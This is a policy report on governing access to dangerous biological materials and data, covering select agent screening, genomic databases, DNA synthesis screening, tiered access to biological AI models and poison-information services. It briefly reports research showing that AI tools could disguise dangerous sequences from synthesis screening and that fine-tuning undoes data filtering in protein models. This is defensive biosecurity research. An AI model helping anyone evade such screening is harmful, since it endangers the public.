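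Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious conviction, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had a court finding about their mental state. Four appealed and lost. These figures show that the FBI applies the legal criteria and that very few people disqualified by those criteria get as far as applying, but the figures aren't evidence that any of the 18 wanted to hurt anyone.

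The check may be useful even with such a low refusal rate. The grounds for refusal are public, so an employer can drop an unsuitable candidate before submitting a name, and someone with a conviction may never apply for the job. If the rules work mainly by putting people off, most of their effect won't appear in the statistics.

The refusal rate doesn't show how many dangerous people pass the screening. If one of the 8,902 approved people had a clean record and was planning an attack, the published figures would be the same. Work in regulated laboratories has caused no reported illness among the general public since 2003. That is good evidence that containment works, but weaker evidence that screening does, because attacks with stolen pathogens were extremely rare before the rules existed.

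### The anthrax letters as an insider case

The anthrax attacks that led to these rules may have been the work of a scientist who would have passed the screening. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, who had spent much of his career on anthrax vaccines. Investigators believed that the spores descended from a flask in his charge. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court heard the evidence.

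If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had the institution, legitimate purpose and years of relevant experience that a registration system checks for. Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after the FBI check became compulsory, so he must have passed it. The check was unlikely to stop him because he had no criminal record.

A suitability assessment would have been more likely to flag him. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records and reported in 2011 that his long history of psychiatric problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance. But the panel already knew that the FBI had accused him, which made the warning signs much easier to recognise. An employer would have to spot them among thousands of scientists, many of whom have been ill or unhappy at some time but are not dangerous.

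There are serious doubts about whether Ivins sent the anthrax letters. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from, and that the genetic link to his flask was weaker than the FBI had suggested. Other people had access to material from the flask. Some of his colleagues didn't believe he could have made the powder unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and compensated.

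The letters give some reason to worry about insiders even if Ivins didn't send them. They contained a strain of anthrax that laboratories used for research, so the spores probably came from a laboratory. If the 2002 rules had been in force, investigators would at least have started with a list of the places that held the strain and the people with access to it. Helping investigators after an attack may be the most dependable benefit of registration.

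### Agents that nobody knew they had

Registration only works for material that somebody knows about. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a proposed rule in the Federal Register, cites at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that discovered a select agent or toxin they weren't registered to have. Many of the samples belonged to researchers who had left without anyone taking over their collections. Some were labeled with outdated names for the pathogen. Others were in laboratories that had stopped working with them, sometimes decades before the rules began.

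The best-known discovery of this kind was in 2014, when staff clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Only two laboratories in the world, one in the United States and one in Russia, are supposed to have the virus.

A hundred reports in about twenty years is a small number, but it is a minimum because it excludes agents still undiscovered in freezers. Some of the institutions that reported may have been registered for other agents, so they were not necessarily all outside the system. Registered laboratories also lose track of agents. Two of the 14 security matters that the programme referred to the FBI in 2024 involved agents that were found outside registered space or were missing from the institution's inventory records.

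CDC proposed an explicit duty to report such discoveries immediately, and a new form for reporting them. Its final rule, issued in December 2024, changed the list of agents and left the other proposals for later. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes a further notice about the form, with a comment period that ended on November 9, 2026.

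A form should produce better information about how these samples get lost, but it may not change what people do when they find one. Having the agent without registration is already a violation, so a scientist who reports an old vial is also reporting their employer, and quietly destroying it would be easier. Promising leniency to anyone who reports promptly might get CDC more reports than the form would.

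### Do the costs deter useful research?

Scientists have complained about the cost of the rules from the beginning. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an early estimate that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. A large research centre could easily absorb the lower figure, but a small laboratory with one freezer of samples might destroy them rather than pay.

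The government has acknowledged this risk. The 2010 order that led to Tier 1, which CustomsMobile reproduces, mentioned concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". Part of the cost is fixed, because an institution has to meet every requirement for each agent on its certificate, even if it holds none of that agent. Keeping a registration in case of an outbreak is therefore expensive, but an institution that gives it up has to apply again. The health secretary can grant short exemptions in an emergency.

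The clearest example is *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that infects cattle, bison and sometimes people. It rarely kills people, and antibiotics work against it. When CDC asked whether three species should stay on the list, 286 commenters wanted one of them removed so that researchers could develop better livestock vaccines and tests. In its final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), USDA agreed that the regulations burdened researchers. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced that all three species would come off the list in January 2025.

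That doesn't prove the rules had held back a vaccine. Many of the commenters stood to gain from the change, and the two agencies also made it because *Brucella* would make a poor weapon. CDC heard similar warnings about cost when it considered adding four hantaviruses, which rodents carry, but it left them off the list mainly because they seldom spread between people and are hard to grow.

The number of registered institutions has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and the end of 2024. This would fit the complaint, but the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. It's hard to tell whether institutions that give this reason sometimes mean that the agents are no longer worth the money.

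Better evidence comes from *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (2010), in which Dias and colleagues studied published research on anthrax and Ebola virus. They found no general collapse in research after the new laws, but each million dollars of funding produced between a half and a fifth as many papers as before. Some of that drop probably reflects the large increase in funding after 2001, which paid for buildings and equipment as well as experiments. The rules do seem to make research slower and more expensive, but how many useful projects they have prevented is unknown. In 2018, Congress required USDA to consider harm to research when it reviews its select agent list, but the health secretary's criteria don't mention it.

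### The rules cover molecules and not sequences

All these checks apply to the possession, use and transfer of physical material. A scientist needs approval to hold a tube of Ebola virus but not to read a paper about it or download its genome.

The boundary between materials and information is easiest to misunderstand with genetic material, because the regulations cover some DNA and RNA. They define synthetic and recombinant nucleic acids as molecules, and they regulate two kinds. One is any nucleic acid that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. The other is a recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a living cell or a laboratory system can use it to make the toxin. The rules don't cover the sequence of a regulated nucleic acid in a database, an article or an email, because the written sequence isn't a molecule. If a company uses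 that sequence to make the nucleic acid, the rules apply as soon as the molecule exists.

California's health department had to register to keep its botulinum strain, but the journal's editors could have read the toxin's sequence without an FBI check.

Registered laboratories must limit who can see files about their agents and protect the computers that control doors and store inventory records. These duties are meant to prevent theft and tampering, and they don't restrict what a scientist may publish.

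The rules don't restrict the sharing of skills either. When a researcher leaves a registered laboratory, the responsible official has to tell the government that the researcher's access has ended, but the rules don't limit whom the researcher can teach.

Regulating only materials makes practical sense. An inspector can count vials, test an alarm and compare a freezer's contents with its inventory, but can't do anything similar for a sequence that thousands of people have already downloaded. Screening the people who read pathogen data requires different rules, which must apply before anyone downloads it.

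## How pathogen data and biological tools are released to approved users

The most established American system for deciding who may download sensitive biological data is NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic and medical information from research participants. The main danger is that someone might identify the participants or use the results to stigmatise them. Pathogen data raise a different worry, but recent proposals for restricting them draw on this kind of system, and dbGaP has been running long enough for weaknesses in its checks to become clear.

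### A request to dbGaP

According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, a researcher applying for genetic data from an earlier study must be a permanent employee of an institution, at the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows can't apply, though they can work with the data under someone who is eligible. The applicant describes the project in a paragraph or two and names the other people who will be responsible for the data, including the institution's IT director. An official with authority to sign for the institution then reviews and co-signs the request.

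Next, the request goes to the NIH committee responsible for that dataset. The committee checks whether the project fits the limits on the data, many of which come from what the original participants agreed to. If they consented only to research on heart disease, the cancer project doesn't qualify. The committee can approve the request, reject it or ask for changes. Many common reasons for rejection are mundane, such as an inadequate ethics approval letter or an official who gave a personal email address.

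Approval lasts one year. Under the data use agreement with NIH, researchers may use the data only for the project they described. They may not try to identify participants or share the data with anyone outside the approved request, and a collaborator at another university has to apply separately. NIH publishes the researcher's name and project description online. A researcher who changes jobs must close the project and apply again from the new institution. At the end of the year, the researcher reports on the work and either renews the request or closes it.

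If data leak, the researcher and the institution must notify NIH within 24 hours and send a detailed written report within three business days of that notice. NIH can immediately suspend or revoke their access to all its controlled-access data.

*Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, found that researchers made about 47,200 requests for NIH's restricted human genetic data in fiscal year 2023, and that NIH committees approved around 78% of them. Between July 2018 and May 2024, NIH confirmed 40 violations. These included ten failures to cite an NIH database in a publication, seven projects that went beyond the approved request, seven security breaches and three cases in which unapproved people got access. The committees imposed penalties in eight cases. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations among the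 42,292 requests NIH had approved by July 2018, or about 0.1%.

These numbers may make compliance look better than it is, because NIH mostly learns about violations from researchers' own reports, their annual updates and whistleblowers. GAO found that the agency doesn't proactively audit whether users follow specific security rules, such as encrypting the data. A researcher who gave the files to a friend without telling anyone would probably not appear in the count.

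One NIH programme, All of Us, monitors researchers much more closely. They analyse data on a cloud platform instead of downloading it. The programme runs random audits, and the platform automatically alerts staff if someone moves an unusually large amount of data.

NIH has also started to exclude whole countries. In April 2024 it told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, partly because reviewing them took too much work. A year later NIH barred institutions in those countries from its controlled-access data altogether. Such a rule takes little work to apply, but it refuses a cancer researcher in China even if the project is good. NIH officials told the auditors that none of the 40 violations involved those countries.

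### Registered access at GISAID

GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, is the best-known restricted-access database of virus sequences. It began with influenza and became the main place where laboratories shared coronavirus genomes during the pandemic. Its entry check is much lighter than dbGaP's because no committee reads a project proposal. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report by Carter and Butchello (2026) for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that users register with an institutional email address and accept the terms of use.

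GISAID therefore checks roughly who someone is, but doesn't approve their purpose in advance. NIH (2025) has proposed a stricter standard for human data. The training provider CITI Program says that, under this proposal, a repository that relies only on registration would not count as controlled-access.

GISAID's restrictions mainly protect the laboratories that contribute sequences. Before GISAID, some countries were reluctant to put influenza data in open databases, where foreign scientists could publish analyses of the data first and give no credit. GISAID's terms require users to acknowledge the contributors and forbid them to share the data with anyone who hasn't registered. Laboratories uploaded millions of coronavirus genomes under these terms, which suggests that some restrictions can encourage sharing.

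The same terms have also caused disputes. In 2021, hundreds of scientists called for researchers to put coronavirus genomes in fully open databases, because the ban on redistribution made it harder to combine datasets and to publish the data behind an analysis. In March 2023, GISAID temporarily suspended the access of scientists who had analysed sequences from the Wuhan market linked to many of the earliest known COVID-19 cases. GISAID, which had written the terms and also decided whether they had been broken, accused the scientists of breaking them by getting ahead of the Chinese team that had uploaded the data. The scientists denied this.

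A registration system like this one records who downloaded what, which could help investigators later, but it would do little to stop a malicious person with a university email account.

### Checking DNA orders and the people who place them

DNA synthesis companies can turn a downloaded sequence into a molecule, so the last convenient point to stop a dangerous sequence is when someone orders it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

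Nucleic acid synthesis companies that follow the US framework check orders for "sequences of concern" and assess whether the customer is legitimate, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Until October 2026, they identified these sequences by checking whether an order's closest match was a sequence from a federally regulated agent, such as a select agent.

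Most DNA orders match nothing dangerous. If a biologist orders a gene for a harmless fluorescent protein, good practice is to confirm that the biologist belongs to a real institution. If the order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, Carter and Butchello report that companies often ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. A vaccine laboratory can still get the sequence it needs this way. If the company checked only the order, it would have to either refuse that laboratory or supply anyone who asked for the sequence.

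American rules on synthetic DNA and RNA currently apply to federally funded buyers. Harvard Medical School told its researchers that, under NIH guidance of November 13, 2026, by July 13, 2027 recipients of federal funding must be buying from suppliers that follow the new national policy. The deadline for benchtop synthesis machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA and RNA, is October 11, 2027. A company with no federally funded customers has less reason to comply, and Harvard's Belfer Center points out that screening requirements don't cover the whole private market. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

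Screening also produces sensitive information. A company needs to know which sequences to look for and which ones its software has missed, but a list of missed sequences would be very useful to someone trying to get a dangerous order past the software. Microsoft researchers faced this problem when they tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. They published the study in *Science* but judged some of the data and tools too risky to release openly, so Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) set up tiered access to them.

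The US biosecurity board wanted roughly this system for the H5N1 papers in 2011, but nobody was available to run it. Running one takes money and staff. One small organisation with similar screening data told Carter and Butchello that it was considering checking each applicant's identity, scientific affiliation and reasons, and requiring a signed agreement. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant and perhaps pay lawyers too.

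### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Each of these systems developed around a particular database or product. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes general rules for new pathogen data, out of concern that AI models trained on such data could learn to predict or design more dangerous viruses. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the idea of data controls, though not this scheme, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

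The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much they could help a model acquire dangerous capabilities. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. Each restricted level adds security measures to those of the level below it.

| Level | Data it covers | Access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
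| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Download logs and limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of the user's stated intent |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and environmental stability, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
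| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use | Analysis inside a secure environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced versions of those traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, a full record of where data came from and went |

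The biggest practical change comes at BDL-3, where researchers would no longer receive copies of the data. They would send their analysis code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data and releases only results that pass a check. All of Us works similarly, and England's OpenSAFELY uses the approach for health records. This approach largely solves the problem NIH's auditors found with downloads. But these health data systems haven't had to support very large AI training runs, and the proposal calls for Congress to fund a platform that could.

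Most data would stay at BDL-0. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that open data speed up discovery, make collaboration easier and let scientists check each other's work, so governments should be wary of restricting them. The controls would apply only to newly created data, before they become generally available. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the riskiest data, but that scientists shouldn't post them online for anyone to download without leaving a trace.

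The proposal also tries to avoid the faults of older systems. Scientists have complained that NIH's data committees can take months and sometimes make decisions that seem arbitrary, with little chance to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and rules that also cover privately funded scientists. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the definitions. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would review the classification.

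Those definitions will be hard to write. The paper criticises American dual-use policies for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", but its own definitions of the four restricted levels use almost the same words. It acknowledges that this work is unfinished and calls for final rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. It also assumes that measurements of what a virus does are more useful to a dangerous model than the virus's sequence alone. Some models already use sequences to make predictions about viruses, and if models can learn enough from them, the levels would need revision.

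### What happens when developers withhold data

The scheme depends on the claim that a model is worse at tasks involving viruses if it hasn't been trained on data about them. Two well-known biological models provided early evidence. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins. That version did substantially worse on viral proteins and little worse on others. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 did poorly on tasks involving human viruses, but no one had trained an otherwise identical version with those viruses included, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

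*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports a better-controlled test by researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They trained matching models with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.

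Filtering worked, and it had more effect on larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, predictions improved for both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Most of the loss was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about some other viral families were almost unaffected on this test.

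The protection did not last, because further training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing for even the largest model cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

That result supports controlling data as well as filtering models, because anyone who has the missing data can undo the filtering once a model's weights are published. It also shows a limit of the BDL scheme, which covers new data and can't withdraw sequences that people have been downloading for decades. The scheme could do more for virus families that scientists haven't yet studied much. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the models mostly got worse on those families and not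 on others, which suggests that a model can't easily make up for missing data with data from related viruses.

The study is limited because it used one type of model, trained each version once, and measured how well the models handled viral proteins, not whether they could help anyone cause harm. It also filtered sequences without comparing them with laboratory measurements of what viruses do, so it can't confirm that BDL-3 and BDL-4 hold the most dangerous data. The researchers called their main conclusion a possible information hazard. They published it to show that other safeguards are necessary, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for the further training.

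### The NTI framework for tools

Carter and Butchello's framework, which NTI published in January 2026, assigns each finished biological AI tool one of four risk levels. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1. A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in the laboratory would be at level 2. Level 3 might include a tool for redesigning one harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy so that it avoids patients' existing immunity. A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and checked against new experiments on different variants would be at level 4.

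Developers would place their own tools on this scale based on how someone might misuse them. New experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms would all raise a tool's level. The report recommends involving biosecurity experts but notes that many developers have no access to them. Two developers could easily give similar tools different levels.

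The checks on users get stricter with each level:

- At level 1, anyone can download the complete model.
- At level 2, users must have a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group.
- At level 3, they also need a reason to use the tool. The developer confirms their identity, for example with a video call or government identification, and looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks.
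- At level 4, they need a specific project. The developer might ask for grant documents or contact someone else at the institution who knows about the work.

These checks drop by one level if the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an application programming interface (API), a connection for sending requests and receiving results. A level 3 tool then needs only the level 2 checks. The developer can watch for strange patterns of use and keep the safeguards in place, which it can't do once people have their own copies. An API can also help scientists who lack powerful computers or programming skills, so restricting the model itself may let more people use it.

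Even the level 4 checks are milder than those synthesis companies often apply to a suspicious order, which is reasonable because the tools supply only designs.

Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that the checks would exclude some legitimate researchers. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poorer country may have as good a reason to use the tool as one at a famous university, but no institutional email address, publication list or colleagues who can vouch for them. The report recommends flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person to make these judgements instead of an automated check. But flexible criteria take longer to apply and make it easier to gain access by deception. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

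Academic developers may have little reason to adopt the framework. An academic at the University of Virginia notes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that promotion committees have only recently started to reward open-source software and that most still wouldn't value a managed release. Developers would also have to maintain the service for years. Funders could help by paying for shared platforms, as the NTI report recommends, but a young researcher would still get more credit for releasing a model openly.

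### Would these rules have slowed the response to COVID-19?

The same academic tested the BDL proposal against the early months of the pandemic in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used this research to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

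The genome would probably have been BDL-1, which calls for managed access and a record of downloads. GISAID's experience suggests that a quick registration wouldn't have delayed vaccine developers for long. But the studies of how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have been BDL-3 or even BDL-4, where scientists would need approval for each use. If the approvals had taken as long as some of NIH's do, they could have arrived after the companies had chosen their vaccines.

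Both versions of the proposal allow exceptions in emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues say policymakers should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), suggests that governments set up expert panels that could make such exceptions.

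*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* raises the objection that a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had ever met. In early January, officials had reported only a few dozen cases in one city. A careful panel could reasonably have waited for more evidence, and the delay would have been harmful.

One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when a new virus starts to infect people, and let the panel restore them for later data if the alarm proves false. Research could then go ahead without waiting for the panel to decide. But scientists can't take back data they have released, and a very sensitive trigger would lift the restrictions for many small outbreaks that never become pandemics. The trigger would need to be narrow, perhaps limited to newly discovered viruses with signs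 of spread between people, and it would have to be settled before the next outbreak.

The NTI framework would have had less to restrict in January 2020, because biological AI tools were much weaker. Developers could do some of the framework's checks years before a future outbreak, such as confirming a scientist's identity and publications, but they couldn't check the grant for a project that didn't exist yet. A laboratory without a grant could still start work on a level 4 tool through an API, since API access requires only a good reason, and apply for the full model later.

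## How toxicologists share information about poisons

Toxicologists publish most of what they know about poisons, and nobody needs approval to read it, even when it concerns the few toxins on the select agent list.

Toxicologists have good reasons to share this information openly. Any hospital may have to treat any poisoning without warning, and its doctors can't wait for a committee to approve a data request, as geneticists must when they want data from dbGaP. An employer needs to know how much solvent vapour will make workers ill. A regulator that limits a chemical has to show evidence that it causes harm above the limit, and companies will want to check that evidence before they pay to comply.

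Toxicologists, editors and governments do restrict some information, including detailed clinical databases, the methods people have used to kill themselves, and estimates of the worst accident a chemical plant could have.

### Safety data sheets and the right to know

The most common document about a hazardous chemical is its safety data sheet, which the manufacturer or importer has to supply. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires these sheets under its Hazard Communication Standard, which dates from 1983. Each sheet has 16 sections, in an order that most industrial countries now share. The sections cover first aid, storage, exposure limits, toxicity and the materials that react dangerously with the product. Employers must keep the sheets where workers can reach them during every shift, and workers don't have to give a reason for reading them.

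Someone with bad intentions could learn from the section on dangerous reactions. But a cleaner who hasn't read it might cause one of those reactions by accident, and accidents are much more common than attacks.

People who live near chemical plants gained similar rights after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of residents in 1984. Doctors there had little information about the gas or how to treat its effects. In 1986 the U.S. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which makes companies report their hazardous chemicals to fire departments and local emergency planning committees. The public can ask to see the reports.

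These laws do allow some secrecy, mainly to protect trade secrets. A manufacturer may leave a secret ingredient's name off the data sheet, but must reveal the name immediately if a doctor or nurse needs it to treat someone in an emergency. The manufacturer can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement afterwards. If there is no emergency, the health professional has to provide both first.

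In the European Union, companies must also tell official bodies, often the national poison centre, what is in their hazardous mixtures. These bodies may use the recipes only to treat and prevent poisoning and for some official statistics. A 16-character code on the label identifies the recipe. A parent can read the code over the phone to a specialist, who can look up the ingredients without revealing them.

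### How a poison centre handles a call

Suppose a two-year-old in England has swallowed some of her grandfather's tablets. Her parents can't ring the national poisons service, because it takes calls only from health professionals. Guidance from an NHS body in the Bristol area, BNSSG ICB's *Toxbase*, tells the public to ring NHS 111, the health service's general advice line. Staff there need to know what she took, how much, when, and how she is now. They can check TOXBASE, the national poisons database, and phone the poisons service if still unsure. They then tell the parents what to do, such as watching her at home for particular symptoms or taking her to hospital.

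If she goes to hospital, the doctor also starts with TOXBASE. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service advises clinicians to phone if the poisoning is severe or complex, if the poison is unknown, or if they are still unsure after reading the database. A specialist in poisons information, who has a background in science, nursing or pharmacy, answers the call and grades the severity of the case on a standard scale. The specialist can refer the case to a consultant toxicologist, a senior doctor who treats poisoned patients, if it is difficult or if the consultant's advice could let the patient avoid admission or go home sooner. The doctor learns much more than the parents did, including which tests to run and how to give an antidote.

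The National Poisons Information Service (NPIS) answered 44,717 calls about patients in the year to March 2025 and passed about one in 18 of them (2,487) to a consultant. Almost half of the calls came from NHS advice lines. About a fifth of the patients were five or younger, and 85% of the poisonings happened at home. The service records every call and logs the clinical details in a database that all its units can see, so a doctor who rings back doesn't have to explain the case again.

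In some other countries the public can ring a poison centre directly. The Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Annual Report 2024* describes a free 24-hour line answered by pharmacists with a national certificate in poison information. Ireland's National Poisons Information Centre also takes calls from the public, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 11,009 enquiries. Most of the human cases were accidents, and 1,236 were intentional overdoses.

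A caller could invent a patient, but they would have to answer questions about age, symptoms and timing, and would hear mostly about treatment. They might still learn whether an amount was dangerous, because advice to go to hospital implies that it is. The British service recorded 127 cases (0.3%) as potentially malicious, but that category describes how a patient came to be poisoned, so it wouldn't identify a caller who invented one.

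### Who can use TOXBASE

TOXBASE has pages on about 21,000 products and plants, with advice on toxic doses, symptoms and treatment. It is free for health professionals in the NHS, for staff of the UK Health Security Agency and the Ministry of Defence, and for healthcare staff and students at British academic institutions. Hospitals and poison centres abroad can also subscribe, and many centres in poorer countries get it free or at a reduced price.

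Members of the public can't register for TOXBASE. Lord Warner, then a health minister, told Parliament that it was "designed for use by health professionals" and that there were no plans to open it to the public (Hansard, 2004). He didn't mention misuse. A page of toxic doses could help someone planning to harm themselves, and it could mislead a worried parent who doesn't know how a child's weight or other medicines change the risk.

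The identity check takes a few minutes. Users register with a professional email address, which the service validates. According to the app's instructions, they also provide a professional registration number. The email address is probably the stronger test, because anyone can look up a British doctor's registration number online. The service doesn't ask users about their project or, once they have an account, why they want a particular page.

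Until May 2024, individual accounts worked only in the app, and people using the website logged in through their hospital department or surgery. Individual accounts now work on both. By March 2025 there were 56,925 of them, but they generated only 13% of the website's page views that month. The rest came through departmental accounts, which show that a request came from a particular emergency department but not who made it. The service expects people to move gradually to individual accounts. It has also removed inactive departmental accounts, which helped to halve their number in a year, to 4,338.

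British users opened about 2.6 million pages in the year to March 2025. Hospitals accounted for more than half of the website's use, while ambulance crews were the main users of the app, which works without a signal. A slower or stricter check might stop a few people from misusing the database, but it would also delay paramedics who are treating patients.

### Advice from someone who knows the case

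Poison centres control dangerous information in an unusual way, by telling callers what the patient needs and leaving out the rest. The FBI check for select agents and the dbGaP committee both examine applicants before giving them access. A poison specialist on a public line knows much less than those reviewers do about who is asking, but much more about why. If part of the caller's story doesn't make sense, the specialist can ask another question, which a data sheet or textbook can't do.

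The facts are often public, so the specialist mainly contributes judgement. A parent who searches online may find an alarming figure for the wrong kind of tablet. The specialist can work out that the child is safe at home, or that she needs help even though she looks well. NPIS says its advice avoids unnecessary hospital visits, and has published research showing that this makes the service cost-effective. The safety benefit is harder to measure because poisoners who never ring don't appear in any record.

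This method also takes many trained people, and there are far too few to answer every question. *Five years of poisons information on the internet* (2006) reports that calls to the British service fell by more than half after TOXBASE moved online, while total contacts by phone and web rose by 50%. NPIS warns that its phone lines couldn't handle the calls if the database became unavailable. In most cases, the trained person is therefore the doctor, nurse or paramedic who knows the patient and reads the TOXBASE page, and specialists handle the cases that the page doesn't settle.

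The service divides its information on medicines in pregnancy in a similar way. Patients can read summary leaflets online, while health professionals can read detailed, referenced reviews through TOXBASE and phone a specialist about a particular patient.

### Leaving the method out of reports

A reporter writing about a suicide cannot know who will read the article or what state they will be in. WHO's *Preventing Suicide: A Resource for Media Professionals* (2023) therefore advises journalists not to describe the method. The code of practice that most British newspapers follow tells them to avoid "excessive detail" about it.

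The strongest evidence for this advice comes from research on celebrity suicides. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined studies from several countries. Suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. The overall rise suggests that the coverage did more than change the method chosen by people who would have died anyway. General reporting on suicide had no clear effect.

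These studies can't fully separate the effect of reporting the method from other features of the coverage, such as how famous the person was or how long the story stayed on the front page. They also mostly compare reports that named a method with reports that didn't, so they can't show how much harm each further detail does. An experiment would be unethical, but something close to one happened in Vienna. In 1987, Austrian newspapers agreed to change how they covered suicides by one method. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck (1998), in *Preventing suicide by influencing mass-media reporting*, found that suicides and attempts by that method in the city fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of the year, and stayed low. Other causes may have contributed, but the size and persistence of the drop suggest that the change in coverage helped.

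Doctors have less guidance when they write up a poisoning for a medical journal. The CARE checklist, a widely used guide to writing case reports, covers consent and treatment but has no item on withholding details of a suicide method, so authors and editors have to decide for themselves. A doctor treating a similar poisoning needs to know the symptoms, the test results and what worked, but rarely where the earlier patient got the substance or how they prepared it. Authors can leave those details out and send them to a poison centre, which may be able to warn hospitals or regulators about a new pattern.

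### Worst-case accidents in reading rooms

American companies with large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals must send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They must include an estimate of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people live within that distance. In the late 1990s, the EPA planned to put these estimates online. Security officials objected that a national database would show terrorists which plants to attack.

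In August 1999 Congress passed a law that required the government to assess both the benefits and the dangers of publishing the data. The EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a fact sheet on the resulting rule, explains that public access would encourage companies to prevent accidents, but that an online database would make deliberate attacks more likely. The government decided to make the estimates available on paper in federal reading rooms around the country.

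EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* sets out the current rules. Visitors who show photo identification can see the estimates for up to ten facilities a month, anywhere in the country. With proof of where they live or work, they can also see the estimates for every facility that might affect that area. They may take notes but may not photocopy or remove the pages. Many rooms require an appointment so that staff can print the documents.

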